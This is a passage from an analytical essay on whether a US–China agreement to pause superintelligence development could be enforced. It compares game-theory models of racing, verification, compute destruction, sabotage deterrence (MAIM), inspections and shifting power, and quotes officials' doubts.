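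Since these dangers threaten the winner too, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game described earlier. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival complies, complying is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so complying is better when

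10p ≥ 1 + p,

which means p of at least one ninth. The assurance version of Gan's payoffs required two thirds. With so much to lose from a race, a government could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat, and Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect.

Another of their examples shows how a government could understand the danger and race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, verification would have to bring Washington's estimate of the chance that China will build one below 10 percent.

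Katzke and Futerman see little use in the commitments that supporters of joint punishment want. When a state's survival is at stake, they write, no realistic commitment could change how it ranks the outcomes. Verification doesn't change that ranking, but it lets each side see that the other is complying. They cite Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centers as an example of enforcement that an agreement probably wouldn't need, because the prospect of conflict between racing powers may be "enforcement enough".

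All of this depends on the lone racer doing badly, which in Gan's payoffs requires a risk of catastrophe above 34 percent. Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that it is rational to ignore the risk and race, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. But a state still suffers a disaster that it shares with the rest of the world. The argument is stronger when the rival is racing anyway, since much of the danger then exists whatever the state does. A state that races against a compliant rival adds the danger itself, so it has to weigh that danger against the prize.

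An agreement that relied on governments' fear of the race would still need inspectors, but not sanctions, council votes or promises of force. However, it would not restrain a government that wasn't afraid. Trump, for example, has ruled out slowing down and evidently doesn't expect to regret winning the race.

### Making a hidden project too slow to matter

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause before superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal is meant to work even if the other side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The aim is to arrange the AI industry so that a state would gain very little by cheating, so the plan does not depend on either government being frightened enough to comply.

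The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side could audit. By the paper's estimate, the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If one government hid all the rest and used them for the most dangerous training it could manage, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, by the paper's calculation.

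Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, defends this reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He says that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects, with vastly more compute, could get there in perhaps a few months. A state that discovered the cheating could therefore overtake the cheater. The penalty is a renewed race in which the violator is at a large disadvantage. The threat still has to meet Gan's condition for a credible restart.

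Plan A would also have frontier developers publish what their training clusters were doing, including their methods and model designs, while data centers that serve customers could stay private. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly government audits, which would give a developer a month to misbehave between visits. With continuous public logs, rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous experiment almost as soon as it began.

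Publication would also let other companies and countries catch up. If several were roughly level, a violator would start without the lead that could turn a short breach into a breakout. Alexander thinks China might accept such a deal partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That prospect gives the United States less reason to sign.

Openness would also help a hidden project, which could read everyone else's results and publish none of its own. Plan A acknowledges this when it imagines a Chinese company finding a way for AI models to keep learning on the job, a discovery that would greatly help any covert project. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader raised the more serious concern that researchers might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader replied that the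 plan includes significant measures to slow that kind of progress. If those measures failed, 1.5 percent of the chips might be enough, and the argument that a hidden project would be too slow would no longer hold.

### Chips that a rival can destroy

The pause creates its own danger, because both countries would keep building data centers during it. In Kokotajlo's example, a country signs the deal in 2029, when it is one year from superintelligence. By 2033 it might have so much more compute that it is only a month away. If the deal then collapsed, the race would be faster than the one the deal was meant to prevent. This is the "dry tinder" objection to Plan A.

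*AI 2040* proposes letting each side destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal. It suggests two methods, both similar to mechanisms that Scher and colleagues left out of their proposed agreement. New chips could be made to stop working unless the rival government keeps sending a code, or the United States could put its new data centers in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them. The staff would presumably wreck the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because a government may suspect that someone has found a way around the code. Putting the data centers abroad is meant to avoid missile strikes near a rival's cities, although he accepts that the step could still lead to a world war. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the host countries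 might not agree to take part.

This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to hurt the government that uses it as well as its rival. A government that could destroy its rival's chips with little harm to itself might do so over a tariff. Because the rival would answer in kind, Kokotajlo expects governments to use it only against something they feared more than the damage to their own economies. They would handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy, backed by threats of tariffs and export controls.

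The running example shows when a cheated state would go through with it. Suppose that the chips added during the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe in a renewed race from 40 to 50 percent. That race is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.7 to each side. If both sides destroy the new chips, they return to the old race, worth 1.0, minus an economic loss L. The cheated state gains from destroying them only if

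1.0 − L > 0.7,

so L has to be below 0.3. Kokotajlo expects the loss to be significant from the start and to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI. The threat would therefore become less believable in just the years when there was more compute to worry about.

By the same numbers, this threat would probably add little to the violator's punishment. A cheated state carries it out only if it expects to keep at least 0.7. The loss is mutual, so the violator also keeps at least 0.7, and 0.7 is what it would have got from racing with all the chips intact. Destruction can take away a head start, because a government that had turned its declared data centers to forbidden research would lose them before it finished. Kokotajlo himself describes the mechanism mainly as a way to make a breakdown less terrible.

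His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asks what happens if a state calls the bluff, and Kokotajlo agrees that one could. He imagines American companies announcing, after years of progress on safety, that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts, but not enough to wreck the world economy over them, so the United States goes ahead and they hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present course because the world would have gained several years and, he reasons, the others would have let the project continue only if they thought things would probably be fine. That last inference is doubtful, because if L is large enough, a government may let a project continue even when it thinks the project is very dangerous.

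### The missing decision procedure

Most disputes under such a deal would concern research that one government considered safe and another did not. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a continual learning technique discovered in China, and Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice is banned if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

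*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the scenario, calls its plan half a deal. The scenario describes how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but gives no procedure for deciding what anyone may do with it. Agreements normally rule out some of the outcomes that raw power would allow, as the World Trade Organization's dispute process is supposed to do. The critic asks whether the plan, without such a procedure, is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic also doubts that the omission is an oversight, because a procedure that favored neither country would need some way to break ties, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give others the deciding vote.

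In the comments, one of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that even a loose arrangement, in which states have full transparency and the power to destroy compute but otherwise improvise, would be much better than having neither.

The critic replied that the looseness would keep governments from signing. They would be accepting a definite new danger in return for protection against a vaguer one, because their main rival could cripple their economy. A country that depended less on AI chips might even gain if everyone's were destroyed. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, since radar can detect a launch, whereas the signal here would be a judgment by experts who often disagree.

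The reply makes a fair case that Plan A would be better than nothing, but it doesn't answer the critic's question of whether anyone would accept it. MIRI's draft treaties do contain a procedure, but the later version would give the United States and China a veto, which supports the critic's suspicion about what the two countries would accept.

### Why a cheated state might want its hands free

Chips could also enforce an agreement themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or block forbidden computations. States could use such chips in two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, each state proves its compliance but can still stop complying. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block computations that break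 the rules, and nobody can change the rules without cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participants.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, because the first state to cheat would gain less of a lead. A ruleset has the advantage that no government could simply walk away, but if one secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, the others would need time to unlock theirs or make new ones. Under a verification agreement, they could respond as soon as they detected the breach.

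They support this with a small model. Complying is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and either losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and the first state to cheat otherwise wins with probability h, then complying is better when

**W(1 − r)h < 1.**

With W = 1.5 and r = 0.1, a government would need a chance of about 74 percent of winning before cheating paid. Fast detection would keep h close to 50 percent, so cheating would look like a poor bet. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, however, the limit falls to 56 percent. Once r passes 1 − 1/W, which is a third when W is 1.5, no head start is large enough to make cheating pay. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from their inequality.)

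The model makes racing look worse than it would to many governments, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a nuclear war. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this. They also say the ranking of the two agreements would reverse if a breach lasting only hours could bring a decisive advantage, because the freedom to respond would then be worthless and states would do better with chips that prevented the breach. They don't consider such a breach plausible at present. If a verification agreement collapsed, it would also leave both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so the race that followed could be very fast.

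Binding a state to punish violations makes its threat more believable, but binding it to comply can leave it helpless when another state cheats. A treaty could include either commitment without the other.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a kind of deterrence that could begin without any agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

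A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises not to, so they would treat its project as a threat to their existence. They would also be able to interfere with it, because advanced AI needs expensive hardware in large, visible data centers, supply chains are fragile, and security at most developers was remarkably lax. A state that foresaw this interference would hold back, or at least proceed in ways that alarmed its rivals less.

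The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, from covert interference through open attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities. Under the proposal, states would make the ladder clear to one another, hold talks about where the limits lie, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that alarm rivals, and use inspections. The simplest form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

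Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The state may have its own reasons to carry out this threat, as with MIRI's Protective Actions.

### Conditions for the threat to work

Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), agrees that states can't be expected to do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence. He tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that it falls short on most.

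| Condition for deterrence | How MAIM fares |
|---|---|
| A state can't take the forbidden step without crossing a red line | Fully automated AI research comes too late in the process to leave a margin for error |
| The other side can monitor the line | Foreign governments would struggle to follow gradual progress from a distance |
| The line is clear to everyone | AI abilities advance broadly and unpredictably, so a state could edge forward in small steps |
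| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks risk escalation, though starting small could help show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the prize | A delay looks small beside lasting dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, because deep uncertainty could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

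Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, which he and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion. He expects a recursion to take months. Abecassis objects that it might go too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state that waits for it is waiting until the last possible moment to react. He also argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to let states demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

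Even more important, he doubts that threatening to sabotage an AI project would deter a state. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. To threaten enough harm to deter, a state would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project. That would be a threat of punishment, which is more dangerous and more likely to escalate.

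Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It may as well try. The running example bears them out in part. A state that gives up after sabotage has spent 0.8 on development instead of the 0.2 that pausing costs, but if mutual compliance then resumes it still gets 1.9. An attempt gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If x is the chance that the others find the project and stop it, trying doesn't pay when

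**x ≥ 0.7 / (3.2 − 1.9),**

or about 54 percent. When the penalty was a return to the race, 32 percent was enough. Sabotage that works is good for everyone's safety, but it also spares the violator the race that would have punished it.

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers, which other countries can see. States would then also have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's later draft treaties follow this approach.

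### The reply from MAIM's supporters

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these and other critics in September 2025. They argue that much of the criticism applies to superintelligence races in general. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead a state to attack too early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. In their view, states will be tempted to attack in any case, and clear escalation ladders and inspections would make that temptation less dangerous.

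They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. States could begin with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, a state could use an early, limited act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far. They add that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act.

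In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence in retaliating reliably or in identifying who was responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison, arguing that preemption needs neither. A developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it.

Proponents concede that some state might race anyway, but think the threat of enforcement would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose less alarming methods. And if it refused all talks while fortifying its facilities, the other states would know that it was determined to race.

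The answer on red lines is stronger than the answer on delay. A vague line can deter a state that fears the consequences of crossing it, as nuclear threats do. But a state that expects only to finish the race later and at greater expense has much less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think any state would race regardless of the consequences against the response they describe, but this assumes the response would be robust.

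Their most interesting claim is that the threat of sabotage could give governments a strong reason to accept inspectors in their data centers, which they will not rush to do otherwise. A rival that could look inside would be less likely to attack by mistake. On this account, MAIM leads toward a treaty and then helps to enforce it. It would also break the circle that Abecassis describes, provided ordinary espionage was good enough to make the first threats believable.

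### A chance of one in four

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written after that reply, Delaney breaks the argument into claims he can assign probabilities to. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, but notes that Russia may have even more reason to sabotage because it can't compete in AI by other means.

He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. An American lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But many influential people in China doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons would be hard for even a very capable system to neutralize.

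If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. He doubts that anything Washington said beforehand could reassure Beijing about how the United States would use such dominance. China might still hold back, because it would fear retaliation, might hope to catch up by copying American models, and would have to act far outside current international norms.

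He also sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China would probably agree to restrain its own development in return. But US leaders might think China was bluffing, move their projects to better-protected sites, or refuse to be seen giving in.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will hold back an American project. He treats whether it should as a separate question. Someone who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long pause may accept a risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war may not. One would advise keeping data centers remote and easy to disable, and the other would advise hardening them.

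An American leader who accepted Delaney's numbers would put the chance that China would both fear disempowerment and act on it at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. In the example, if sabotage only ended the project and restored mutual restraint, deterrence required a 54 percent chance of sabotage, so the leader would go ahead. If sabotage set off an open race, deterrence required only 32 percent, so the leader would hold back. This comparison slightly overstates MAIM's deterrent effect, because Delaney counts a six-month delay as success while the example assumes that sabotage stops the project.

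### What states save by promising nothing

Joint punishment is weakest when a government must act against its own interests to keep its commitment. Leaving enforcement to each state avoids this problem, because restarting its own AI program or stopping another state's threatening one can serve a state's interests. A single state can also act on intelligence that it would never share with a council. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would apply equally to countries that had refused to sign, which matters while no binding agreement exists.

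These benefits go mainly to the strongest powers. Canada or Brazil can't threaten to win a race, and neither could easily sabotage an American or Chinese project. Under a purely individual system, such countries would have to hope that one superpower's interests matched their own. A violator would face retaliation from one rival instead of losing most of its trade. With that smaller penalty, deterring it would require a higher chance of detecting violations in time. Individual enforcement also leaves some temptation to let others do the work, because if several countries could sabotage a project, each would prefer that another take the risk.

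Each state would also judge the evidence for itself. Suppose five powers are watching a lawful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a violation. If any of them may attack alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If three must agree first, it is below 1 percent. But requiring agreement also makes a response to a real violation less likely. If each power has a 30 percent chance of being willing to act, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent, while the chance that three or more do is only 16 percent. These figures treat the five judgments as independent. Real governments would share intelligence and adopt one another's suspicions, so both differences would be smaller.

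## The case that no such threat will hold

The threat of joint punishment, a renewed race or sabotage can deter cheating only if a government decides that its rivals' response would outweigh what it gains by cheating. Doubters expect at least one major government to decide otherwise. They argue that racing is the better choice whatever a rival does, that no great power can safely admit the inspectors who would catch cheating, and that an agreement made today will stop suiting one side once the balance of power changes.

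### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues formalizes the argument for racing. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by c. (B and x had different meanings in earlier sections.) One country's expected payoffs are as follows.

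| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **The country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and pays c. It gains if

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.**

If its rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, both countries therefore accelerate, although each would be better off by c if neither did. When c is too large for the inequality to hold, they are in an assurance game.

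Suppose that being first is worth 5 and being second is worth 1, as in Gan's example, and that the slower country has a one-in-five chance of being first. The left side is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so racing is the best choice unless the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by at least 1.2, about a quarter of the value of winning.

An expected penalty for a lone racer would add to c on the right side. If c were 1.0, an expected penalty of 0.2 would be just enough to remove the temptation to race against a compliant rival. But it wouldn't help a country that expected its rival to race, and if both countries in a two-country agreement broke it, nobody would be left to punish them.

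Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In a longer version of the model, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, collecting returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable only if the baseline pays better than lone acceleration in those interim returns by more than

**[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].**

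With the same numbers, the second bracket is 0.2. When AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline payoff per round has to be only about 0.02 higher. At 50 percent it has to be 0.2 higher, and at 90 percent 1.8 higher. Countries that can punish a defector by racing in every later round may do better, but that punishment has little effect when the next round may be the last.

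Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs verification. In all their games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, and it can punish only the violations it can detect. But by their own inequality, verification is not enough when the prize is large. In the one-round dilemma, a country accelerates even with proof that its rival is complying.

Two of their assumptions favor racing. The first is that somebody always builds AGI, so the baseline is a slower race and the countries cannot choose to stop. The second is that the risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a race adds no danger. They acknowledge that a model without these assumptions could give different results. If a second racer added enough risk to lower a country's payoff by more than 1.2 in the example, that country would do better to stay out of a race its rival had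 begun.

### What the winner would get

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in three steps. The payoff numbers show only how a state ranks the outcomes.

| | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the risks of a race** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
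| **After doubting the prize** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After counting the benefits of cooperation** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman describe the risks of war, lost control and misused power, and also warn that competition might push people to hand over power gradually. Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend, would not by itself remove most of these dangers. A race would also leave less time for that work and for the laws and institutions it requires.

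Some people doubt that cheating would let a state dominate the others, because dominance may require a very long lead. A state might gain control of the world with AI 15 steps ahead of a rival's, but perhaps not with AI one step ahead. A long lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal a finished model or sabotage the next one. If AI improved itself fast enough to create such a lead, its owner would be more likely to lose control of it.

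The conclusion depends heavily on the last step. Counting the risks lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but each state still does better by racing. Doubting the prize makes racing and holding back equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races. Racing is then never worse than holding back and sometimes better, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is no longer dominant. A state has a positive reason to comply only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. With those final numbers, it should comply if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to comply.

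That higher value assumes states can make cooperation work, which the doubters deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small deviations. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same, so believing that a race is inevitable could help cause one. They also argued in July 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. But a government choosing now must consider what its rival believes, and American officials have since spoken as if the race were already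 under way.

### Inspections that expose the inspected

A government that wanted to avoid a race might still refuse to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state could always prove its compliance by letting its rival look everywhere. They show that if such full access had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the rival would learn of a breach immediately and be no worse off than without a deal.

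Inspections that detect cheating may also show where a state is weak. They must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states can't reach a deal.

The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose that inspections are the only way to detect cheating, and that their results would also help the inspecting state if it started a race, raising its payoff from 1.0 to 1.0 + 3q, where q is the chance of detecting cheating. It prefers the agreement, worth 2.5, as long as q is below 50 percent. Deterring the inspected state requires a q of 32 percent, so a deal is possible. If the inspections were twice as revealing, the inspecting state's payoff would be 1.0 + 6q and q could not exceed 25 percent, which is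 too low to deter cheating. A joint penalty of 1 would make a deal just possible again by lowering the required q to 22 percent. Credible punishment could therefore let states rely on less intrusive inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To confirm that the programs had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the programs and protecting him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

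The same problem limited what the great powers could agree on between the world wars. They capped large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but they did not cap armies or air forces. Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, but the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised.

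### Separating proof from secrets

States have sometimes found ways to prove compliance without exposing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept this at its own sites. Later in the decade its negotiators proposed access to just one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it, and the two countries banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

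Coe and Vaynman identify several conditions that make such arrangements easier. If both sides trusted a third party to be impartial and to keep out spies, it could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Better satellites and other sensors could replace some visits. Open societies have less to hide, and inspections are safer at sites with few other secrets. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

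Large data centers are fairly easy to find, but outsiders can't tell exactly what they are computing from their size or power use. A commercial data center may hold few state secrets, but a leading developer's training cluster contains research that a rival would like to copy. This makes inspections dangerous, and more so if the armed forces also use the cluster. Chips that could prove what they had computed, like those Aarne and Petrie study, would do much the same job as the sensor at the missile plant, but the technology isn't ready. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment of its verification methods rates core work on physical inspection and on preventing leaks as not started or not on track.

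### A bargain that outlives the balance of power

Even perfect monitoring may not preserve an agreement if one side expects to become much stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as a commitment problem. A declining state will accept a bargain only if it expects to get at least as much as it could by using its power now. The rising state can promise generous terms, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms for itself. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage, even though both states would gain more from a bargain that held.

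Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the change in power has to be. Two states divide a continuing flow of benefits, and either can fight for all of it, which destroys a share d. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks now when

**Δ(1 − d) > d.**

The left side is what it would lose by waiting, and the right side is what war would destroy. If war destroyed 20 percent of the benefits, an increase of more than 25 percentage points would lead to an attack. If war destroyed half of them or more, no increase would be large enough to lead to one.

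Nuclear war would destroy far more than half of the benefits, so the condition gives little reason to expect a deliberate one. But a state might have less destructive ways to use a temporary advantage, such as leaving the agreement and racing while it was still ahead, or sabotaging its rival's data centers. If this wasted only 5 percent of the benefits, an increase of little more than five points would be enough to meet the condition. However, Powell assumes that fighting settles the matter permanently, which sabotage might not do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, uses Fearon's theory to argue that preemptive war is a significant risk as one state approaches superintelligence.

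In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could hold AI talks with China because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted the talks would be happening if China had such a lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). If he is right, an agreement that let China catch up would remove one of Washington's reasons for accepting it.

Friedman makes this objection to Plan A, whose shared research would help Chinese companies reach the frontier. Washington would find it hardest to make the concessions most likely to win over Beijing, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

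Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a state has broken a term, but it doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. A new American president or Congress might see the agreement as a bad bargain even if China had obeyed every rule. He notes that Plan A's own forecast puts the risk of the deal failing or being badly weakened within a decade at about 48 percent.

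Changes in power also weaken threats of punishment. Suppose a signatory would lose 0.3 by backing down from its promise to punish. It will punish a violator if it would lose only 0.2 by doing so. If the violator grows strong enough to raise that loss to 0.6, the signatory will back down, although the treaty hasn't changed.

The best reply is that states can adjust a bargain in small steps. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side stronger and leads it to ask for more. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two states never fight. War becomes a risk when a single concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state gains a mountain pass that makes its next attack much easier. Powell finds that if fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, war is certain only if the jump is at least d / (1 − d).

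Superintelligence might cause a sudden jump in power. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that no single advance in AI is likely to be decisive, governments could revise the agreement's terms as their strength changed. If they are wrong, these revisions could work for years and then fail when a decisive advance arrived. A pause could reduce the danger by slowing the change in power, but only if it also limited the growth of compute, because more compute would make a later breakout faster.

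Friedman favors a gradual approach. He would start with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited access to civilian data centers. Concessions would be reversible, and states could withdraw after giving notice. This could keep an agreement acceptable as power shifted. But easy withdrawal is hard to combine with joint punishment, which has to deter a state from leaving just when it has the most to gain by leaving.

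### The doubts in Washington

By September 2026 senior American officials were making similar arguments. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises. He compared the situation with the Cold War and said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A social media account linked to Chinese state media was just as wary, saying that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies.

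On September 8, Bessent gave two reasons for not slowing down. He said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

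The remark about China's refusal fits an assurance game, in which good evidence of Chinese restraint could change American policy. The remark about a Chinese victory suggests that the gap between winning and losing is so large that racing would be worthwhile even if the rival complied. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, hopes the refusal matters most. It argues that the two governments need a shared interest rather than mutual trust, and that the Chinese Communist Party has one because an out-of-control AI could threaten its hold on power. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is some evidence of a shared interest, but exchanging test methods doesn't require either country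 to slow down.

In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, published a more sweeping rejection, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In it, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block enforcement against itself. They expect it to treat an AI agreement the same way, with American law holding American companies to the rules while the Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore them. Sacks says that China has rejected a slowdown, but Dodge and Hochberg think it wants AI arms control so that it can catch up while others obey.

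This is a reason to distrust Chinese promises, but it's weaker evidence about how China would respond to a credible threat. Their concrete example of China's record concerns telecommunications equipment, where cheating brought commercial gains and little danger to China. They also argue that inspectors can't usefully count AI the way they count weapons, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (According to a note in the paper, an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument.) The objection is strong against limits on how people use AI, but weaker against limits on the chips and electricity used for training.

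Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. But they report smuggling and other ways around the existing controls, and estimate that such advantages stay useful for five to ten years. Their alternative therefore also depends on catching violations, and the United States would have to decide what to do when its advantage ended.

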